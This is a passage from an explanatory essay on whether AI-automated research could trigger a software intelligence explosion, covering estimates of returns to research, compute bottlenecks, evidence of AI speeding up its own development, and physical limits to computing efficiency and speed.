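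Josephson considers it a crux of the debate whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones. The speedrun's best-known product, the training method Muon, suggests that some do. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. That run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 400,000 times as much as the speedrun's starting recipe.

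But Moonshot first had to adjust the size of Muon's parameter updates and add a safeguard against attention scores that grew out of control in larger runs. It reported that Muon needed about half the compute of AdamW, the usual method. Researchers at Stanford, who tuned both methods carefully, measured a smaller advantage that shrank as models grew, from about 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. A small experiment was enough to find the idea, but measuring its benefit at scale and finding out what would go wrong took much larger ones.

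Small experiments can also miss an improvement. Switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule saves so little compute in small runs that the gain is hard to notice. Hoffmann and colleagues found the Chinchilla rule by training more than 400 models of different sizes and extending the trend. Chan and colleagues cite this work, and the earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues, as evidence that researchers can extrapolate from very small scales, but the rule that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated turned out to be wrong.

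DeepSeek had more chips than the speedrunners but fewer than its American rivals. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. To make up for the slower links between its H800 chips, its engineers wrote low-level code that ran much of the communication at the same time as the arithmetic, substituting skilled labour for hardware.

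DeepSeek still needed large experiments. The 2.8 million GPU-hours it reported for DeepSeek-V3 cover only the model's own training, not the earlier research and tests. Before committing to 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek tested it by training a model with about 230 billion parameters on roughly 900 billion tokens of text. If that model used 21 billion parameters for each token, as the similar DeepSeek-V2 did, the test took about 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the compute used in the final run. DeepSeek also built on the transformer and mixture of experts, which other researchers had already tested. A company can save a great deal of compute by learning from other people's experiments, but a superintelligence trying to go beyond everything published would have fewer relevant experiments to draw on.

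### If only experiments drive progress

Some forecasts assume that extra researchers make no difference at all. In the model that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025, algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate that depends only on its present level and on experiment compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra compute helps. If E grows at a steady percentage each year, A grows at λ/β times that rate in the long run. If E stops growing, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. With β = 1, for example, A would gain the same amount each year, so if the first doubling took one year, the tenth would take 512 years.

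They used this to forecast the time horizon of AI systems, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system can complete half the time. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending plans implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued. They would reach 80% reliability on such tasks seven years later than the trend suggests.

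As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In each family, the time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports their account of how training compute affects the time horizon when the algorithm is fixed, but it doesn't show that finding a new algorithm depends only on experiments.

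They call that assumption contestable and point out that it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. They also show that a model that includes researchers gives the same prediction as long as staff and compute grow at similar rates. We therefore can't use past growth to determine which model is right, because companies were adding both staff and compute. The models' predictions would differ sharply for a company that gained a million AI researchers and no new chips.

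The compute-only model fits one recent development poorly. In the model's data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Anthropic's figures for its best models rose eightfold between early 2025 and early 2026, which implies a doubling every four months. For the model to explain this, the growth rate of compute would have had to rise by about three-quarters. The known figures show no such increase, but companies disclose too little about their research compute to rule one out.

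### How to find out

Newer theoretical work hasn't settled this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

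Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Varying AI labour rather than human labour would cost less. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

The survey would probably reveal little about the maximum speed, even if the managers answered perfectly, because doubling the labour has a similar effect across a wide range of limits. With equal weights, it speeds up progress 1.33-fold if ρ is −1, 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41-fold if ρ is 0, yet progress can at most double if ρ is −1 and has no limit if ρ is 0. The company would learn more by giving some teams a hundred times as much AI labour without any more compute for experiments. The formula predicts that this would speed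 up progress about 2-fold, 4-fold and 10-fold for the same three values of ρ.

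## Whether improvement can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose AI systems take over all the research on AI software. Each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more of these systems, which can then find the next gain sooner. But the next gain is also harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. Progress speeds up only if the number of systems grows faster than the difficulty of finding new gains.

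*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and its first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so any number of doublings would fit within eight months.

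### Returns to research

Forecasters summarise this contest in a single number, the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency twice. It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. A workforce twice as large does that research, so the doubling takes

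2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. In the example, r is about 0.63 when the number of papers triples each time and about 1.7 when it grows by half.

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, so any number of doublings together take less than five times as long as the first alone. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about 14 times as long as the first.

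| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling compared with the first | Time for 40 doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 | 35,000 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 4.8 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 3.6 months |

If the headroom is finite, the doublings eventually stop. Forty doublings make twelve orders of magnitude, the midpoint of Forethought's estimate of how far AI software could improve. If the headroom were only 500-fold, the gap between Grok 4's training and a human lifetime of learning on Carlsmith's central estimate, there would be nine doublings. At r = 1.5, nine doublings would take 4.2 months and forty would take 4.8. A smaller headroom would therefore greatly reduce the total improvement but barely shorten the time it took, because the first few doublings take most of the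 time. In reality, r could not stay constant. It must fall towards zero as efficiency approaches its limit, because further research then yields almost nothing.

Progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson think efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that replacing human researchers with far more AI ones might immediately cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, five doublings, or about a thirtyfold gain, would take about 300 days, though later years would bring much smaller gains. They think developers now achieve roughly a thirtyfold gain in a year from better software, better chips and more spending combined.

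### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson start from the median improvement of 28% a year that Sherry and Thompson found for problems with a billion items. The number of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US grew by about 7% a year over several decades, which suggests an r of about 4. This estimate is very rough, as they admit, because most programmers don't do research on algorithms.

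For fields closer to AI, they quote Epoch AI's central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning from less data in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Even the estimate for image recognition, which they consider the most relevant, has a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

These figures cover efficiency alone. Eth and Davidson think that improvements after pre-training might double r, and that new capabilities might double it again, so they put r at 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments and could make the easy discoveries at each new scale of training before moving on to the next. These adjustments are all guesses. The midpoint of the final range on a logarithmic scale is 1, the dividing line between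 speeding up and slowing down.

Ho and Whitfill later estimated r for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third area, so only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, so they missed people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful.

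Chan and colleagues used these results to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate once AI systems did all the research. They averaged them across the three areas and assumed that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, which is one estimate of its present pace. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

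Their doubling times shrink faster than the formula above implies. The averaged figures give an r of about 1.39, so by that formula each doubling should take 82% as long as the last. The difference arises because the figures also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, since people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace of progress, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. Both estimates assume that compute and data never run short.

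The estimate of r also depends heavily on how fast efficiency has improved, which is disputed. The staff of leading AI developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. If staff numbers are a fair measure of research effort, r exceeds 1 only if efficiency has grown faster than that. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pre-training algorithms improve about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models, which would make r about 0.5 and 1.1 respectively. The older estimate of threefold a year gives 1.3, and Ho's estimate of tenfold gives 2.7. The lower values are the most relevant to a system on a fixed stock of chips, because it would get no further benefit from growing training runs.

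### If people still do part of the research

Modelling progress with a single r assumes that AI systems can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, drops this assumption and divides progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on the tasks that AI has already mastered. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

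An efficient AI that could do only some research tasks would have a limited effect on output, because people would still have to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited efficiency would raise research output only about sixfold. If it could do 90%, the limit would be about 370-fold. An AI that could do every task would also be of limited use if the chips could run only a few copies. If those copies matched the output of the existing human staff, they could at most double the total.

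Tadepalli combines several estimates of efficiency growth into a single figure of 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of this growth by the logarithm of the growth in staff gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a list of all research tasks and when AI became able to do each one, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizons. These have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. But METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths may not reflect well how researchers spend their time.

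Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only efficiency fell short in another 37%, and only capability in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing that the growth rate of efficiency is the unknown that matters most. No run in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85% of runs in the fifth with the fastest did.

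The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it would be. It also leaves out some possibilities that would make an explosion more likely. In the model, AI never automates all research, and if AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, that would count only as doing an existing task more efficiently.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

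The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical of all such forecasts. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude greater than ours.

Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is too slow for what most people mean by an explosion. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim of growth this fast needs far stronger evidence than a demonstration that it is possible.

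A period of rapid growth is not enough either, because growth often levels off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion and growing more slowly.

Thorstad expects AI research to slow down because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more.

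Defenders can reply that falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion, because r already accounts for the decline. Chips improved by about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, or one every two years. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so keeping up the pace took eighteen times as much research effort, or about 4.2 doublings. Thorstad's own example therefore implies an r of about 5. Davidson's earlier hardware estimates were similar, at about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips. Chip progress didn't accelerate because better chips did not turn into more chip engineers, whereas better AI software would provide more AI researchers.

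This reply doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because an explosion needs r to stay above 1 through many doublings. The estimates for AI come from short periods, and computing power was growing fast during most of them. They are a reason to take acceleration seriously, but they are weak evidence about whether it would continue through a trillionfold improvement.

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the resources that produce it. Computing power that doubles every two years grows 33-million-fold in fifty years, but it is unclear in what sense machines became 33 million times as intelligent in that time. Scaling laws suggest that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, since each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's error only slightly.

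This objection can be put in terms of r. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of training raises the research output of the resulting AI by a factor of 2^q, where q may be less than 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − q) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if

r × q > 1

At r = 1.5, q has to be above 0.67, so each doubling of training efficiency must raise research output at least 1.6-fold. If intelligence rises far more slowly than its inputs, and research output rises only as fast as intelligence, even a high r won't produce an explosion.

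The objection is weaker against improvements that reduce the compute a model needs to run. If a developer halves the compute an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, even if none of them is more intelligent. But most estimates of r come from data on training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to convert this into a number of researchers. The conversion could also favour acceleration. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case a modest gain in ability could contribute more to research than many extra copies.

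### The time a training run takes

The formula for r assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of one month, the fortieth doubling would take about five minutes. But training a leading model can take three months or more, and a better training method doesn't enlarge the workforce until someone has trained a model with it. If each generation took three months, the feedback loop could run only four times a year. Progress could still speed up, because each generation could bring a larger improvement than the last, but the previous generation's researchers would have to produce it.

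On a fixed stock of chips that are already busy, developers could shorten training runs only by using fewer operations. Eth and Davidson give the example of a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency, which would let a developer finish in a third of the time and still use ten times the effective compute. If the first run took three months and each later run took 0.8 times as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit within 15 months.

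Shorter runs use less compute, however, so if efficiency doubled between generations, each new model would have only 1.6 times the effective training compute of its predecessor, instead of twice as much. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They add that the length of a run is partly a business decision. When progress is fast, a model that takes three months to train may be out of date before it is finished, which would give developers more reason to choose shorter runs.

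Some improvements avoid the wait. Faster kernels and better software for using tools help an existing model immediately, and developers can improve the same model with further rounds of post-training. Chan and colleagues don't know how much these methods could achieve, and they found no direct evidence on how strongly training time would limit progress.

### Whether AI is already accelerating its own progress

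AI systems already help with AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether this feedback is strong enough today for progress to accelerate. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score, so a doubling adds about 4.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. They also assume that efficiency and total research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. For progress to accelerate without more chips or staff, those 4.5 points would then have to double research output, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

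The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was still unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey for the technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have needed to be roughly ten times as productive.

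Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. The true gain may be well below 9%, because they think the fourfold figure is probably too high and engineering is only part of research. But their threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The 9% estimate also averages over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may contribute more per point.

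Developers' own reports show that AI is rapidly taking on more of their work. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared research decisions made by people and by Claude models, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

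None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and people are poor judges of their own productivity gains. An earlier METR study found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

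METR's time horizons show faster progress since 2023, but AI is unlikely to have caused much of the speedup, because it wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025. Larger budgets and new training methods are more likely causes.

If AI begins to accelerate its own progress, the acceleration may not last or spread to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that a computer can check easily, such as making code run faster. This could produce what they call a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up, then slows once the parts that AI can't improve account for most of the computing a model needs, as Amdahl's law implies. AI could also become much better at programming and mathematics without improving similarly at work where success is harder to judge.

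Forecasters disagree about how soon to expect further acceleration. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different event, because an AI could build its successor without any human help and still take longer to build each generation than the last.

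## The physical limits of computing machines

Even if software stopped improving, a superintelligence could still design better chips. The laws of physics limit how much computation any machine can do with a joule of energy and how fast it can work, but today's chips are far below most of those limits.

### The heat released by erasing a bit

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release heat when it erases information. Erasing a bit of memory sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so two different starting states lead to the same result. But the basic laws of motion never merge two states into one. Lloyd (2000) explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the information must therefore go somewhere else, either to another part of the memory or into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

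Physicists measure this kind of disorder as entropy, which equals k ln W for a system with W possible states, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Erasing a bit halves the number of states the memory could be in, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that takes heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature (300 kelvin) takes at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

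Davidson and colleagues used Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases about 8 bits. They rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They put today's chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

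Ten erasures per operation is very few. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates, one for each pair of digits, and it overwrites their outputs at the next multiplication. With its adders included, the circuit would erase well over a hundred bits per multiplication, which would reduce the headroom by about one order of magnitude.

The figure for today's chips was also a little high when Davidson and colleagues published it in March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists Nvidia's B200 at 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second on 1,200 watts, or 3.8 × 10^12 per joule. The B200 reached 8.3 × 10^12 per joule at 4 bits, but the limit of 3 × 10^19 is for 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip nearly matches the estimate. Nvidia gives its peak as 17.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera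 Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts its power at 2,300 watts. That is 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, 6.6 orders of magnitude below the limit.

### The nearer limit for silicon transistors

Nearly all of today's chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which has a much lower ceiling on energy efficiency. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that ceiling for Epoch AI in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* by adding up the least energy a future chip would need to switch its transistors and charge the wires between them.

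Each switch has to use far more energy than Landauer's minimum because heat jostles electrons, which can flip a switch by accident if the energy barrier between on and off is too low. The chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle of its 1.83-gigahertz clock, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. With a barrier of 40 kT, about 60 of those would be errors. Raising the barrier to 60 kT would reduce the errors to about one every three months, but each switch would then use 87 times Landauer's minimum. Ho and colleagues assume between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch, and between 30 and 3,000 switches for each 4-bit operation.

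The energy needed to charge the wires is

E = C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance per metre of wire (how much charge it takes per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation and V is the voltage. Capacitance has barely changed in 15 years. Voltage offers more room, since going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy 12-fold. Much below 0.2 volts, circuits become so slow that the current leaking through their transistors wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves.

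The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The work of multiplying grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so Ho and colleagues divide by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the likely range is 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Their published range for the wires appears to use V where the formula has V². With V², the most favourable assumptions would give 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule instead of 1.3 × 10^18.

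The estimate is optimistic for ordinary chips because it counts only short wires, like those inside an arithmetic unit, and leaves out fetching numbers from memory, which takes much more energy. But a superintelligence would not be limited to ordinary chips. Ho and colleagues exclude carbon nanotubes, optical connections, analogue circuits and designs that calculate inside the memory, any of which might do better.

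Rubin has used little of this headroom. At 16 bits it does 1.7 × 10^12 operations per joule, only about a quarter more than the H100, so its efficiency could still improve about 170-fold. At 8 bits it does 2.7 times as many operations per joule as the H100. This fits Dettmers's complaint that recent gains have come largely from less precise arithmetic.

The table gives the estimates in 8-bit operations and the electricity a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need if the chips ran at their peak. The brain's figure uses Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second.

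| Machine | FLOP per joule | Electricity for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 9.8 million kWh |
| Rubin | 7.6 × 10^12 | 3.7 million kWh |
| Human brain | 5 × 10^13 | 560,000 kWh |
| Best CMOS chip (central estimate) | 1.2 × 10^15 | 24,000 kWh |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10^19 | 0.9 kWh |

On these numbers, Rubin is within a factor of seven of the brain's efficiency, and silicon could eventually overtake it. But if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, it would be about four times as efficient as the best possible CMOS chip.

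### How fast a machine can compute

To carry out an operation, a machine has to change from one state into another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this takes a time of at least

t = h/4E

where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds) and E is the machine's average energy above the lowest it could have.

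*Spacetime foam* (2008) includes a short proof. In quantum mechanics, a system's state is a combination of parts with definite energies E_n, whose weights p_n add up to 1. Each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time t and the original state has a real part equal to the sum of p_n cos(2πE_n t/h), and an imaginary part made up of the matching sines. The two states are fully distinguishable only when both parts are zero. For any x of zero or more,

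cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Applying this to every term and setting both parts of the overlap to zero gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/4E.

One electronvolt, a typical energy for an electron in a chemical bond, allows up to about 10^15 operations a second. An H100's clock is about half a million times slower. Its transistors also use far more than one electronvolt, because each logic gate in an ordinary chip moves millions of electrons (*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, 2025).

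Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied the theorem to a one-kilogram computer that uses all its energy to compute, including the energy in its mass. By E = mc², it has 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. It would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and even if it made only one error in every 10^10 operations, removing the errors would give off about as much power as the Sun. A computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, might reach 10^40 operations a second. That is about 19 orders of magnitude more than the New Carlisle data centre, though Lloyd counts operations on single bits, and one FLOP takes many of those. He cautions that nobody may ever reach these limits.

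Lloyd's total is less certain than the theorem behind it. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described theoretical machines whose clock speed at a given energy can increase without limit as their programs get longer. He concluded that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and that a firm limit also needs assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel.

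### Distance and heat

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100's clock. Signals in a chip's wires are slower, and Markov notes that they can't cross a modern chip in a single tick. In a data centre 300 metres across, a signal takes at least a microsecond, or about 1,800 ticks, to cross the building.

This delay also limits how much a designer can gain by adding processors. In t ticks, a signal can reach only the processors within a certain distance, and their number grows as t³ if they fill a three-dimensional space. Each can do at most t steps in that time, so no more than about t⁴ steps can contribute to a single result. A calculation of 10^24 steps would therefore need at least about a million ticks, however many processors share the work. If the processors lie on a flat surface, the limit is about t³ steps, and the same calculation would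 need at least about 100 million ticks. David Fisher derived this limit in 1988, and Markov considers it one of the few that are reasonably tight.

Light-speed delays hardly matter for a mind that thinks at human speed. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and cross the brain in roughly 1.5 milliseconds. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so the computer could be spread across a small country. But if a mind ran a million times as fast as ours, as in Yudkowsky's example, its computer could be only 45 centimetres across to keep the same delay relative to its speed of thought.

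Heat would then become the main problem. On Carlsmith's central estimate, this mind would need 10^21 FLOP per second. Rubin chips would use about 130 megawatts to supply that, and a 45-centimetre cube would have to shed more heat per square metre than the surface of the Sun. With the best CMOS chips in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the cube would use about 850 kilowatts, and its surface would give off slightly less heat per square centimetre than an H100 already does. At the Landauer limit, it would use 33 watts. These figures leave out the memory the cube would also need.

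Dense machines are hard to cool because doubling the width of a cube gives it eight times as much circuitry but only four times as much surface. Engineers can run coolant through the machine, but the channels take up space and push the circuits further apart. Heat has already changed processor design once. In 2004, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip because it would have needed awkward cooling, and manufacturers switched to putting several slower processors on each chip. Nvidia now cools its Rubin racks with liquid that enters at up to 45°C, so colder liquid could remove more heat.

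### Whether refrigeration helps

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 4 kelvin releases 75 times less heat than at 300. But a refrigerator then has to move that heat up to room temperature. Even a perfect one uses so much energy that the total for each joule of heat at 4 kelvin is

300 ÷ 4 = 75 joules

which cancels the saving exactly. Real refrigerators do worse.

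A computer in deep space could do without a refrigerator by radiating its heat into the cold sky, but cold objects radiate very little. A machine that gave off a megawatt of heat at 300 kelvin would need a radiator of about 2,200 square metres. If the machine performed the same erasures at 4 kelvin, it would give off only 13 kilowatts but need a radiator of nearly 1,200 square kilometres.

Refrigeration can still help chips that use far more energy per operation than Landauer's limit, as all commercial chips do. Cold transistors leak less and can work at lower voltages, and some metals become superconducting, carrying current without resistance. By 2014, researchers had built superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin that used less energy per operation than Landauer's minimum for an erasure. The circuits could do this because they didn't erase information, but Markov writes that they apparently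 couldn't scale up.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees its output can work out its input. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. The reversible Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores it to 0.

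Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, showed in 1973 that any computation can run entirely on reversible operations. The computer keeps every intermediate result until it has the answer, copies the answer, and then runs the whole program backwards to return the rest of its memory to its starting state. This takes about twice as many steps and a lot of extra memory. A program of a trillion steps that stored one bit at each step would need 125 gigabytes, more than an H100 has. The computer needs less memory if it reverses the program in stages, but then it has to repeat some of the work. It also has to erase any errors it corrects, and Landauer's limit applies to that erasure.

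Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuits can also recover the charge they use. An ordinary gate applies the full voltage at once and wastes the energy as heat. In adiabatic computing, the voltage rises and falls gradually, and most of the energy flows back to the power supply. The slower the change, the less heat each operation gives off. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the reversible computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use fourfold. Two such chips can therefore do the work of one at full speed using half the power. Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which shortens the distance data has to travel (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

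Reversible computing is a poor answer to a shortage of chips, because it saves energy by using more chips. An Nvidia H100 chip sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. At those prices, a company that bought a second chip to halve its electricity bill would spend $30,000 to save $1,500. The second chip would make more sense if chips became very cheap or electricity very scarce.

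Engineers have only recently begun to build such chips with their own energy-recycling power supply. In August 2025, Vaire tested one called Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for its adding circuit at 500 megahertz. If this means an ordinary circuit would use 1.41 times as much energy, the saving is 29%, which is consistent with the first report.

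Ice River contains only simple circuits. Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*) that the company had focused mostly on the power supply and would improve the logic in its second chip. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the company's early chips as proofs of concept rather than commercial products. The principle works in silicon, but a 30% saving is tiny next to the 3-million-fold gap between today's chips and Landauer's limit. Nobody has shown how much of that gap reversible chips could close at a useful speed.

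### What quantum computers could add

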